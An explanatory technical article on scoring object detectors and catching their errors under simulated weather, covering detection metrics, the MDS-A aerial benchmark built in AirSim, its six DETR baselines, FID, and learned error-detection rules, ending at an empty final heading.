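# Testing object detectors, and catching their errors, under simulated weather shifts

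## What detectors output, how they are scored, and what counts as an error

Object detection means locating the objects in an image and assigning each one a class, such as pedestrian or vehicle. Object detectors, the models that do this, learn from images that people have labeled with the correct locations and classes. Driver-assistance systems and surveillance cameras use them. A detector trained on clear-weather images often does worse in fog, rain or snow, and researchers measure this drop with benchmarks, which are shared, fixed sets of images for scoring detectors. Several benchmarks use simulated weather, including MDS-A, a set of simulated aerial images that Ngu, Taparia and colleagues introduced in *Multiple Distribution Shift* (2025). Related research tries to catch a detector's errors while it runs, when there are no labels to check its output against.

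### From an image to a list of boxes

An object detector takes an image, such as a drone photograph of a street, and returns a list of detections. Each detection consists of a box (four numbers that fix its position and size), a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, write the output for an image X as f(X) = {ĉᵢ, b̂ᵢ, p̂ᵢ}, where ĉᵢ, b̂ᵢ and p̂ᵢ are the class, box and score of detection i.

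The neural network inside most detectors produces far more boxes than the detector should output. A post-processing step drops the boxes that the network classes as background, removes near-duplicates (non-maximum suppression) and keeps the highest-scoring boxes that remain, up to 100 per image on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. On COCO images with 7.3 objects on average, Oksuz and colleagues still counted 86.4 detections per image from one detector, ATSS. Systems therefore usually ignore detections that score below a confidence threshold. Oksuz and colleagues found the best balance of errors at a threshold of about 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for another detector, Faster R-CNN, and at those settings both returned about six detections per image. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean quite different things from two detectors, and the number of errors on an image depends on the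 threshold.

### Matching and scoring

An evaluator scores the list by comparing it with the ground truth, the correct boxes and labels. The evaluator needs a rule for when a box is close enough, and the standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a true box is 10 by 10 pixels and a detected box of the same size is 2 pixels too far to the right, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. If the detected box is 4 pixels off, the IoU falls to 60/140, or 0.43.

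*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for analysing detection errors, gives the usual matching rule. A detection is correct if it has the same class as a true object and its IoU with that object is above a threshold, normally 0.5. Each true object can match at most one detection, so if several qualify, the one with the highest IoU counts as correct and the others as false positives.

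The matching gives three numbers. Suppose the street has 10 true objects and the detector returns 8 detections, 6 of them correct.

- Precision is the share of detections that are correct: 6/8 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of true objects that the detector found: 6/10 = 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

A detector's score does not go up when it correctly places no box on empty road. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) leaves out these "true negatives" because there is no useful count of the boxes a detector could have placed but didn't.

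Precision, recall and F1 are computed at one confidence threshold, while mean average precision (mAP) covers the whole range. For each class, the evaluator sorts all detections in the test set by confidence and works down the list, computing precision and recall over the detections seen so far. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is the average precision for that class, and mAP is the mean over classes. The COCO version also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The box that sat 2 pixels off would pass at only four of the ten, so a COCO-style mAP can be much lower than one computed at 0.5 alone.

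mAP is a limited guide to how a detector behaves in use, because it may not fall when the detector outputs extra false boxes. When Oksuz and colleagues added dummy boxes with zero confidence to detectors' output, average precision did not change. Anyone who has to act on the boxes also needs precision and recall at a stated confidence threshold.

### Three kinds of error

In the street example, two of the eight detections are wrong. One has a wrong label because its box is on a parked van but is labeled "construction". The other encloses a patch of empty wet road and is a ghost detection, meaning one that matches no true object. Four true objects have no correct detection. One is the van, and the other three are missed objects, which have no box at all.

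Bolya and colleagues divide errors more finely, into six types. A box has a wrong-label error if its IoU with an object of another class is at least 0.5, and a background error if its IoU with every object is at most 0.1. Boxes between those limits are badly placed, with or without the right label. Such a box matches nothing under the 0.5 rule, so in the simpler division it is a ghost and its object is a miss. The remaining type of false positive is the duplicate, a second box on an object that already has one.

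An evaluator has to match boxes to objects by position before comparing labels, because otherwise a mislabeled object can't be told apart from a detection where no object exists. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) does this on MDS-A. It pairs boxes with true objects at an IoU of 0.5 or more, regardless of predicted class, and keeps the boxes that match no object as false positives.

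These error names describe the detector's output and can mislead about the cause. According to *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), which traces why detectors miss objects, most of what *TIDE* counts as localisation error arises in the part of the detector that classifies objects.

The three kinds of error affect a vehicle differently. A ghost pedestrian can make a car brake suddenly, which is a hazard, but Pathiraja and colleagues put more weight on recall because a missed pedestrian leads more directly to a collision. A wrong label can be as bad as a miss. They cite the fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which the car's system classified a person as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time.

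Many error-catching methods are filters that examine the detections and discard the suspicious ones.

| Output | Detections | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the detector returned it | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Without the two wrong boxes | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Without the two wrong boxes and one correct box | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A perfect filter leaves recall unchanged, because recall measures the share of true objects that have a correct detection, and removing boxes never adds one. Removing the false "construction" detection leaves the van absent from the output. Correcting the label would recover the van, but a filter doesn't correct labels. If the filter also discards a single correct box, it loses everything it gained in F1. Ngu and colleagues saw the same trade-off on one of their MDS-A test sets, where error detection rules,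 which are learned rules for discarding suspect detections, raised one detector's precision from 0.35 to 0.62 but lowered its recall from 0.27 to 0.25.

Lowering the confidence threshold can recover some missed objects, but only those for which the network produced a low-scoring box. *TRIM* (2026) justifies its monitor for laser-scan detectors partly on the grounds that a miss may leave no candidate detection at all, so confidence scores alone cannot reveal it. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, call the worst case a silent failure, in which the detector returns an empty list although there are people in the scene.

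### Faster R-CNN and DETR

The stage at which a detector loses an object depends on its design, and two designs recur in the weather benchmarks. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits detection into two stages. A convolutional network first turns the image into a coarse grid of features. At each of roughly 2,400 grid positions, a small region proposal network starts with nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. It adjusts each anchor and gives it an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the box holds an object of any kind. The best of these adjusted boxes, called proposals, go to a second module that assigns each a class and refines the box. The paper's main results use 300 proposals per image. An object that no proposal covers never reaches the second module.

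*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, short for "detection transformer", which needs neither anchors nor a step to remove duplicates. A convolutional network again extracts features, and a transformer then processes them together with a fixed number of learned vectors called object queries. Each query outputs either one box with a class or "no object". There are many more queries than objects in a typical image, so most outputs should be "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one query, choosing the pairs with the smallest total mismatch in class and position. This discourages two queries from detecting the same object. On COCO, DETR roughly equalled Faster R-CNN overall, with better results on large objects and worse ones on small objects. The weakness on small objects is a problem for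 aerial images, where a pedestrian may be a few pixels wide, and all six baseline detectors of MDS-A are DETR models.

### Distribution shift, and two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Developers usually train and test a detector on images from the same source, so its score holds for that source. A distribution shift occurs when later images come from a different distribution. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) separates three forms: covariate shift, where the look of the inputs changes; label shift, where the frequency of the classes changes; and concept shift, where the relation between what an image shows and the right answer changes. It places weather mainly under covariate shift, since snow changes how a van looks but not its correct label. In the notation of *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), with X for the input and Y for the correct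 answer, P(X) differs between training and test while P(Y|X) stays the same. Dense fog may not meet the second condition, because a grey patch that meant empty road in the training images may now have a van behind it.

Detection scores can drop sharply even without bad weather. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, trained detectors on satellite images from one climate zone and tested them on others. In their results for the tropical zone, the shift between zones cut Faster R-CNN's COCO-style mAP from 7.2 to 3.9, and that of DINO, a newer transformer detector, from 11.0 to 5.6. Both lost about half their mAP, so DINO was no more resistant to the shift.

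Al-Emadi and colleagues call such test images out-of-distribution, although every class in them is familiar. Ngu and colleagues use the term in the same way for their mixed-weather test sets. In the large literature on "out-of-distribution detection", however, the term refers to images whose content the model never learned to recognise. *COOkeD* (2025) states explicitly that the aim is to spot new classes, and that known classes under different light or in a different style count as in-distribution. Under that definition, a foggy street full of cars is in-distribution.

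A detector should respond differently to unfamiliar objects than to familiar objects seen through fog. Oksuz and colleagues put both cases into one test. They took 45,000 images of familiar objects, made copies corrupted by fog and other effects at three severities, and added 110,000 images that contain no familiar object. The detector should reject the images with no familiar object. It should accept the corrupted images and still find the objects in them, except at the highest severity, where rejection is also acceptable because the image may no longer hold enough information. Recognising unfamiliar content well is therefore not evidence that a method can catch errors in fog.

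### Why researchers simulate the weather

Images of real bad weather are hard to collect, and someone has to label each one. *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles* (2022) notes that few annotated training sets cover the conditions in which crashes are likely. More images would not solve the deeper problem that weather rarely changes alone. Photographs of snow tend to come from other places than photographs of sunshine, with a lower sun, thinner traffic and people in heavier clothes. If a detector misses more pedestrians in the snow photographs, the cause could be the snow or any of these other differences. Pathiraja and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, because nobody can repeat the same real street scene with the same pedestrians in different weather. In CARLA they could set the fog to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% and choose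 the pedestrians, and the simulator supplied the ground truth. AirSim, the simulator used for MDS-A, has similar controls for rain, snow, fog, dust and falling maple leaves.

Because a simulator controls the weather, it can show that weather caused a drop in recall, but it gives much weaker evidence of how large the drop would be on a real road. Diet and colleagues point to earlier work on image classifiers that found little or no correlation between robustness to synthetic shifts and robustness to natural ones.

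### Catching errors without ground truth

Test-time error detection means judging, without ground truth, whether a detector's output on a new image is wrong. Engineers also call it run-time monitoring or introspection. It can act at several levels, which differ in what they can do about missed objects.

The smallest thing a system can reject is a single detection. For example, a rule might discard a pedestrian box because it overlaps a vehicle box. The points above about filters apply to such a rule. A system can also reject all of one model's detections of a class, such as every vehicle box that a particular detector returns on an image. This makes sense mainly when several detectors run side by side, since another model may have found what this one missed.

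Judging the whole image is coarser than judging each box, but it allows a warning about objects the detector did not box. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a monitor to predict whether a detector had missed any person in an image. On COCO, with the monitor set to a 5% false-positive rate, person recall among the accepted images was 84.5%, compared with 64.3% without the monitor. Recall rose because the system rejected images in which the monitor predicted a miss, not because the monitor found the missed people. A car or a human operator still has to handle the rejected images.

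The last setting is the confidence threshold. Raising it removes ghosts but also true objects with low scores, and lowering it brings both back. How well either change works depends on calibration. A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match its actual performance, so that about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Oksuz and colleagues also require the score to reflect how well the boxes fit. In dense simulated fog, Pathiraja and colleagues saw DETR return ghost pedestrians with scores as high as 0.8. A few such cases do not prove bad calibration, since even a calibrated detector would be wrong about one in five times at that score. But a threshold high enough to remove them would also remove every real pedestrian with a lower score.

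## MDS-A: aerial images from a simulator under six weather conditions

MDS-A stands for Multiple Distribution Shift - Aerial. Ngu and colleagues published it in May 2025 in the proceedings of a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Every image shows the same simulated city from above, and the sets differ in their weather. The dataset includes six trained detectors, so other researchers can measure how much a change of weather reduces a detector's performance and test ways to catch errors made by publicly available detectors.

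### Making the images

Ngu and colleagues made the MDS-A images with AirSim, an open-source simulator for drones and cars that Microsoft created in 2017. AirSim is a plug-in for Unreal Engine 4, a game engine, which draws the scenery. They placed a simulated drone at random positions in a city and took pictures with its camera pointing straight down. The dataset's web page, Arizona State University's *Error Correction through Multimodal Interpretable Meta Conditions*, names the scene as CityEnviron.

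AirSim generated the bounding boxes along with the images, and the research team sorted the objects into four classes: pedestrians, vehicles, nature and construction. Generated boxes are an advantage in fog because the simulator has the position of every car, including those that a person labeling a foggy photograph couldn't see. But the ground truth may include cars that the fog hides completely. No detector could find those, so the highest possible recall in the heaviest weather may be well below 1.

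AirSim has had weather effects since November 2018, according to Microsoft's change log, *What's new*. *AirSim APIs*, the manual for Cosys-Lab's offshoot of the simulator, lists eight weather settings: rain, snow, maple leaves, dust, fog, road wetness, snow on the road and leaves on the road. Each takes a value from 0 to 1. The scale has no physical unit, so a fog setting does not correspond to a known visibility in metres, or a rain setting to a known rate in millimetres per hour.

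Unreal Engine draws at least some of the weather effects as objects in the three-dimensional scene. In May 2021 Microsoft made falling leaves visible in depth images, which record the distance from the camera at each pixel, so the leaves must have positions in the scene. To a drone's downward-facing camera, a leaf 10 cm wide and 4 m below looks as wide as a person 50 cm across and 20 m below, so a detector that has seen few falling leaves may box one as a pedestrian. In an example from Arizona State University, the detector trained on maple leaves can tell leaves from pedestrians, while the one trained on snow has some trouble.

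The three road effects work only if the user adds suitable surface materials to the scene, and Ngu and colleagues name only the five effects in the air. If they left the road effects off, the snow in MDS-A does not cover the streets and the rain leaves the roads dry. In real aerial images, snow on the ground causes most of the change in appearance. A detector that works well in MDS-A's snow may have learned only to ignore white specks, which would not be enough over a snow-covered city.

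Microsoft has archived AirSim and will make no further updates, though the code is still available, according to Microsoft Research's project page, *Aerial Informatics and Robotics Platform*. The last entry in the change log is from January 2022, more than three years before MDS-A appeared. Former AirSim engineers now develop a successor, which they describe in IAMAI Simulations' *Project AirSim*. It runs on Unreal Engine 5 and comes with instructions for converting old scenes. Anyone who wants to add to MDS-A has to choose between the archived program and its successor. The new game engine may well draw the same city differently, so images from the successor could differ from the originals in more than their weather.

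### Training sets and test sets

For each of the five weather training sets, Ngu and colleagues set one effect high and the other four low, choosing the exact values at random. A sixth training set has no weather effects. Each of the six has 1,000 images and comes with a held-out set of 100 more in the same kind of weather.

| Weather | Boxes in the training set (1,000 images) | Boxes in the held-out set (100 images) |
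|---|---|---|
| No effect | 13,320 | 1,267 |
| Dust | 11,257 | 1,255 |
| Fog | 11,099 | 1,406 |
| Maple leaves | 12,295 | 1,077 |
| Rain | 11,528 | 1,299 |
| Snow | 11,462 | 1,368 |

Three larger test sets contain mixed weather, in which several effects can be high at once. They have 1,000 images each, with 11,117, 12,466 and 12,558 boxes. The whole collection has 9,600 images and about 115,000 boxes, or roughly 12 per image.

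The no-effect training set has 20% more boxes than the fog training set. This is probably because the sets show different random views of the city, rather than because fog hid objects from the labeling, since fog has the most boxes among the held-out sets. If so, a difference in score between two sets reflects both the weather and the other differences between the images. Ngu and colleagues illustrate the effects with a single view rendered in each kind of weather, so AirSim could have rendered the same 1,000 views for every set, which would have removed those other differences.

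### Six detectors and their scores

The six DETR baselines use ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, to extract features. The team trained each detector on a single training set. Arizona State University describes the models as fine-tuned, which means training an existing model further on the new images.

All six detectors used the same training settings. Each went through its 1,000 images 500 times at a learning rate of 0.00005. Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) add in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* that training used batches of 64 images, which makes about 8,000 updates per detector, and that the team selected the best version of each model by mAP.

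The table gives F1 before any error detection.

| Detector | Its own held-out set | Test set 1 | Test set 2 | Test set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The six detectors perform about equally well on the weather they were trained on. Mixed weather lowers every score, and the no-effect detector's score drops the most on all three test sets. On test set 1, its F1 falls by more than half, while the other five drop by between 0.12 and 0.16. It was trained on the most boxes, so a shortage of examples does not explain its larger drop.

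Test set 2 is by far the hardest. On test set 1, the five detectors trained with weather have a recall of 0.53 to 0.55 and a precision of 0.56 to 0.60. On test set 2, their recall is only 0.25 or 0.26 and their precision is 0.40 to 0.46, so in the harder weather they mostly fail by missing objects.

The no-effect detector fails differently, with a precision of 0.16 and a recall of 0.14 on test set 2. If these figures pool all four classes, it found about 1,700 of the 12,466 objects and returned about 11,000 detections, of which about 9,000 were wrong. By the same calculation, the maple-leaf detector found about 3,100 objects and returned about 3,800 wrong detections. The no-effect detector thus finds fewer objects than the others and returns many more false boxes. This would be expected if it mistakes leaves, snowflakes or other specks for objects, but some of the wrong detections may be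 real objects with the wrong label, and the published scores don't separate the two.

It also means a filter that discards suspect detections could help the no-effect detector the most. A filter can help the other five much less on test set 2, because three quarters of the objects have no correct detection even before filtering.

Ngu and colleagues give neither the IoU nor the confidence threshold behind these scores, so an F1 of 0.57 here is not comparable with the same score on another benchmark. They also report only totals over the four classes, so the table would not show if a detector reached a respectable F1 by finding trees and buildings while missing most pedestrians. For a detector on a search-and-rescue drone, missing pedestrians would be the most important flaw.

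### Fréchet Inception Distance

Ngu and colleagues wanted a measure of how far each training set is from the test sets. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues had introduced for scoring image generators. FID compares two sets of images. A network called Inception, trained to classify everyday photographs, turns each image into a list of numbers (2,048 in the usual version) that describe its content and appearance. The evaluator then computes, for each set, the mean μ of these lists and their covariance Σ, a matrix that records how much each number varies from image to image and which numbers vary together. The distance between set 1 and set 2 is

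FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr stands for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the squared distance between the two means, so it is large when the average image in one set looks unlike the average image in the other. The second term is large when the images in one set vary more than those in the other, or vary in different ways.

With one number per image, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the number is brightness, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in one set, and a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 3 in the other. The FID is then 3² + 1² = 10.

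Two sets with the same mean and covariance have an FID of 0, and FID has no upper limit. The FID between the fog training set and the mixed-weather images is 73.3, which Ngu and colleagues take as a sign of a large shift. This number is hard to interpret by itself because FID comes out too high when the sets are small, and 1,000 images are few for estimating how 2,048 numbers vary together. Two sets of 1,000 images in identical weather would also have an FID above 0, so the FID between them would be a useful baseline for judging the 73.3.

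The fog result suggests that FID may not predict which detector will fail. Such a prediction would be useful because FID needs no labels, so an operator could compare a day's images with each training set and choose a detector accordingly. If a large distance meant a large loss, the fog detector's F1 should drop sharply in mixed weather. On test sets 1 and 2, however, it dropped the least of all six detectors relative to its own held-out set, by 0.12 and 0.36. On test set 3 it dropped the most among the five detectors trained with weather, by 0.19 against 0.15 to 0.18 for the others. The fog detector does have the lowest final F1 of those five on every test set, but it also had the lowest F1 on familiar weather.

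On test sets 1 and 2, five of the six detectors score within 0.02 of each other, while the no-effect detector's score is far from theirs. That gap is almost the only difference FID could predict on those sets. FID would pass a meaningful test if the no-effect training set were clearly the furthest from all three test sets. Ngu and colleagues chart the distances but do not compare them with the detectors' scores, and they single out fog as the distant condition. Even a clear pass would rest on one detector out of six, each trained once.

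FID may also be a poor guide here because it summarises whole images, while an object in a drone image may cover only a tiny area. Thin, even fog can change the look of every pixel yet leave cars easy to find, whereas scattered leaves change the image much less overall but may each cause a false pedestrian detection. FID also relies on features that Inception learned from ordinary photographs, which look little like a simulated city seen from above.

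### What the comparison isolates

Five of the six detectors were trained on all five weather effects, not just one. The fog training set, for example, also contains rain, snow, dust and leaves at low intensity, and the other four weather training sets are mixed in the same way. Only the no-effect detector is tested on effects that were entirely absent from its training set. For the other five, the test sets add high intensities of effects that were weak in training, and images that combine several strong effects.

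This probably explains much of the gap. A detector trained on images with a few drifting leaves can learn not to classify leaves as pedestrians, even if fog dominated those images. The near-identical scores of the five detectors on test sets 1 and 2 fit this explanation, since it seems to matter little which effect was strongest in training. The scores would also fit a more general explanation, that any disturbance in the training images makes a detector less dependent on a clear view. Training sets with only one effect would help separate the two explanations, but MDS-A has none.

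Two further comparisons would show whether specialising is useful. The first is to run every detector on every held-out set, for example the fog detector on the snow images. Ngu and colleagues report each detector's results only on its own held-out set. The second is to train a seventh detector on all 6,000 training images. Ngu and colleagues kept the sets apart to emphasise the separate effects of the weather conditions, but an engineer with access to all the images would normally start with a detector trained on all of them. If that detector did as well on mixed weather as the best of the six, there would be little reason to keep six. The images are public, so others can run both comparisons.

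Using a single city also has both an advantage and a drawback. Because the training and test images come from the same scene, unfamiliar architecture or road styles cannot cause a drop in F1. But a detector can also learn this city's particular buildings and cars, which reappear in the test sets. Al-Emadi and colleagues found with satellite images that a change of place alone can reduce detection performance. A drone flying in fog over a new town would encounter changes in both place and weather, but MDS-A covers only the change in weather.

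The mixed weather is even further from real conditions. Ngu and colleagues designed the test sets to simulate natural shifts, but some of the combined effects seldom occur together in real weather. Rain clears dust from the air, and maple leaves do not usually fall in a snowstorm. Real storms also darken the scene. AirSim can move the sun, but it does not do so by default, and Ngu and colleagues describe changing only the weather. The test sets are better understood as a stress test with five adjustable disturbances than as a sample of real bad weather.

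The held-out sets are too small to rank the detectors on familiar weather. With about 1,300 objects, a measured recall of 0.65 has a margin of error of ±0.026, and the true margin is larger because objects in the same image tend to be found or missed together. In-distribution F1 scores range from 0.67 to 0.73, which is not much wider than that interval. Each detector was also tested on a different held-out set, so some may have had easier images.

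The team may also have chosen the final version of each detector using the same images it was later tested on. In the download, each dataset has one folder of training images and one of validation images. If the validation images are the 100 held-out ones, and the team used them to select detectors by mAP, then the in-distribution scores are slightly too high and the measured drop in mixed weather is slightly too large. Neither problem threatens the main result, because the fall from 0.68 to 0.31 is far larger than any such error and the mixed test sets have ten times as many images.

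### Twelve more test sets

Three test sets with unexplained differences in difficulty are a weak basis for conclusions about weather. Leiva and colleagues added twelve more to evaluate ways of combining the six detectors. They chose the intensity of all five effects for each new set, and named the sets after the number of effects that share the same intensity level.

UM stands for "unimodal", where one weather effect dominates, and BM for "bimodal", where two do. HUM is a version of UM with an especially strong dominant effect. MM means that most of the effects share a level, and AM means that all five do. Leiva and colleagues expand these as "most models" and "all models", although the terms refer to weather effects. The table shows how the six detectors did individually. "Best" is the highest F1 among them on each set, and "average" is their mean F1.

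| Test sets | Effects at the same level | Best F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UM (3 sets) | One | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| HUM (1 set) | One, very strong | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| BM (3 sets) | Two | 0.33 to 0.42 | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| MM (3 sets) | Most | 0.32 to 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.40 |
| AM (2 sets) | All five | 0.18 to 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.18 |

Leiva and colleagues also rescored the three original test sets. For sets 1 and 2, their results are within 0.01 of the earlier ones. For set 3, their best F1 is 0.54, while Ngu and colleagues reported 0.57, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 between the two papers should not be treated as meaningful.

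The differences in this table are much larger. With all five effects present, even the best detector has an F1 of about 0.2, well below any weather-trained detector's score on the original test sets. Results on those sets therefore understate how badly the detectors can fail. Adding a second strong effect also lowers the best F1 considerably, from about 0.55 on the UM sets to between 0.33 and 0.42 on the BM sets. There is no clear further drop from two effects to most of them.

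These results do not show that combining weather effects is harmful in itself, because each added effect also raises the average intensity of the weather. Leiva and colleagues found that F1 generally falls as that average rises. The HUM set comes closest to separating the two factors, because it has higher intensity without more effects. The best F1 on HUM is about 0.1 lower than on the UM sets, which suggests that intensity matters even when only one effect is strong, but this is only one set. A cleaner test would hold the average intensity fixed and divide it among one, two or five effects.

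Another puzzle is that no detector exceeds an F1 of 0.56 on the UM sets. Each of AirSim's five effects has its own training set, so whichever effect dominates a UM set, one of the six detectors was trained on images in which that effect was strong. That detector would be expected to score close to its in-distribution F1 of about 0.7. The dominant effect may be stronger than it was in training, or the weaker effects may be at different levels. If so, a detector can lose a fifth of its F1 in a kind of weather it was trained on, and choosing a detector by the type of weather alone would work poorly. Leiva and colleagues report only the best and average scores, so we can't tell whether the matching detector scored highest on each UM set.

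## Error detection rules: flagging a detector's likely mistakes

Ngu and colleagues also tested whether learned rules could catch the six detectors' mistakes in mixed weather. These error detection rules need no access to a detector's internals. They check each detection the detector returns and discard any with a property that often accompanied errors in earlier, labeled images. Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* for a different task, working out from a GPS track whether a person was walking, cycling, driving or taking a bus or train. In *Metacognitive AI*, Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024) class it as a kind of metacognition, in which a system reasons about its own processes.

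### The form of a rule

Each rule belongs to one detector and one class. A rule for pedestrians has the form

error(ω) ← pred_pedestrian(ω) ∧ (cond₁(ω) ∨ cond₂(ω) ∨ …)

where ω is a detection, the arrow means "if", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". A detection counts as an error if the detector labeled it a pedestrian and at least one of the chosen conditions holds. One condition is enough. If an engineer wants a rule to fire only when two things are true together, that combination has to be a condition of its own.

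MDS-A comes with a set of conditions, and Ngu and colleagues give two examples: the colors inside the box have to be green, and a pedestrian box should not overlap a vehicle box. Both are requirements on a correct detection, so breaking one is a sign of an error. The green requirement presumably applies to the "nature" class, since a lack of green is suspicious in a tree but not in a car.

Neither sign is reliable by itself. In an aerial image, the box around a person getting out of a car overlaps the car's box, and some trees are not green. People therefore list candidate conditions, and an algorithm uses labeled data to select which ones to use for each class and each detector. For the GPS tracks, Xi and colleagues used a speed limit, which flags a "walk" faster than any walk in the training data, and the predictions of classifiers that each recognize a single class. *Adversarially Robust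 Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* mentions two more conditions for aerial images: whether the center of a pedestrian box lies on a street, and whether the area of a box is far from the average for its class. According to the paper, the drawback of the street condition is that it needs a map of the streets in the image, which a drone over an unfamiliar town may not have.

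### How DetRuleLearn builds a rule

Xi and colleagues' learning algorithm, DetRuleLearn, takes labeled images, the detector's output on them and the list of candidate conditions. A rule's support is the share of the detector's detections of a given class that the rule flags, and its confidence is the share of those flagged detections that are wrong. DetRuleLearn tries to raise precision as far as possible without lowering recall by more than ε, a limit the engineer chooses.

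The algorithm counts how many wrong detections (POS) and how many correct ones (NEG) a set of conditions flags.

1. Start with no conditions.
2. Set aside every condition that would push NEG above ε × N × P / R, where N is the number of detections of the class, P its precision and R its recall.
3. From the conditions that remain, add the one that gives the highest POS.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no condition fits.

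In the limit in step 2, N × P is the number of correct detections, and dividing it by recall gives the number of true objects. The rule may therefore discard correct detections for at most a fraction ε of the true objects.

Suppose the training images contain 200 pedestrians, and a detector returns 150 pedestrian detections, of which 120 are correct. Precision is 0.80 and recall is 0.60. With ε = 0.05 the rule may discard up to 10 correct detections. There are three candidate conditions:

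| Condition | Wrong detections flagged | Correct detections flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Box overlaps a vehicle box | 12 | 6 |
| Center of the box is off the street | 10 | 3 |
| Box has an unusual size | 15 | 14 |

The size condition catches the most errors, but DetRuleLearn rejects it because it would discard 14 correct detections, which exceeds the budget. DetRuleLearn then adds the overlap condition, which catches 12 errors, compared with 10 for the street condition. Suppose that 6 of the 10 wrong detections off the street also overlap a vehicle. The street condition then catches only 4 new errors, but DetRuleLearn still adds it because the total number of discarded correct detections rises only to 9, which is within the budget. DetRuleLearn then stops. The finished rule flags 25 detections, 16 wrong and 9 correct. Its support is 25/150, or 0.17, and its confidence is 16/25, or 0.64.

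The street condition caught 10 errors by itself but only 4 new ones when added after the overlap condition. As a rule grows, adding a given condition never catches more new errors than it would have earlier. Mathematicians call functions with this kind of diminishing return submodular. Finding the best set of conditions exactly could mean trying every combination. Picking the best next condition at each step avoids that search, and for submodular functions there is a proven limit on how far the result can fall short of the best set. The running time grows with the square of the number of conditions and in proportion to the number of detections, so the method takes little computation compared with training a detector.

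When the budget is large, DetRuleLearn can add conditions that lower precision. The steps Xi and colleagues published check only whether a condition fits the budget, not whether it raises precision. They prove that the gain in precision can't exceed support times confidence, and the algorithm maximizes this upper bound instead of the gain itself. In the example, a condition that flags 1 wrong and 9 correct detections would lower the detector's precision, yet DetRuleLearn would add it if the budget allowed. Ngu and colleagues set ε to 0.5 on MDS-A. In the example, that would allow the rule to discard 100 of the 120 correct detections, and DetRuleLearn would add all three conditions.

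### A learner that aims at F1

Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, saw a mismatch in this approach. DetRuleLearn aims at the precision of the class, although the purpose of a rule is to find errors. They instead maximize the F1 of error detection, in which a "hit" is a wrong detection that the rule flags:

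error F1 = 2 × POS / (flagged + wrong)

"Flagged" is the number of detections the rule flags, and "wrong" is the number of wrong detections of the class, flagged or not. The paper's algorithm, RatioDetRuleLearn, has no recall budget. At each step it adds the condition that flags the fewest additional detections per additional error caught. It continues until no condition catches any new errors, then returns the rule with the best error F1 among all those it built along the way.

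Kricheli and colleagues tested both algorithms on image classifiers that give each image a fine and a coarse label. A typical condition is that the two labels contradict each other, as when a classifier labels a vehicle a T-14, which is a tank, but gives it a coarse label other than "tank". For comparison, they also tested a neural network trained to predict the classifier's errors.

| Error F1 (%) | Military vehicles | ImageNet, 50 classes | OpenImages, 36 classes |
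|---|---|---|---|
| RatioDetRuleLearn | 83.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 |
| DetRuleLearn | 82.6 | 72.8 | 46.5 |
| Neural network | 80.2 | 69.0 | 63.7 |

RatioDetRuleLearn did best on all three datasets, though only by a small margin on the military vehicles. DetRuleLearn did much worse than the neural network on the OpenImages data, so rules don't always beat a less transparent method.

Adding a condition can raise error F1 while lowering the F1 of the remaining detections. In the pedestrian example, the two-condition rule has an error F1 of 2 × 16 / (25 + 30) = 0.58. Suppose the size condition would catch 7 more errors but discard 12 more correct detections. Error F1 would rise to 0.62, so RatioDetRuleLearn would include the condition, but the F1 of the pedestrian detections would be only 0.65, compared with 0.69 before any filtering. This may be acceptable to someone who wants warnings about doubtful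 boxes, but probably not to someone who discards the flagged boxes, as Ngu and colleagues do.

### What a rule does to precision and recall

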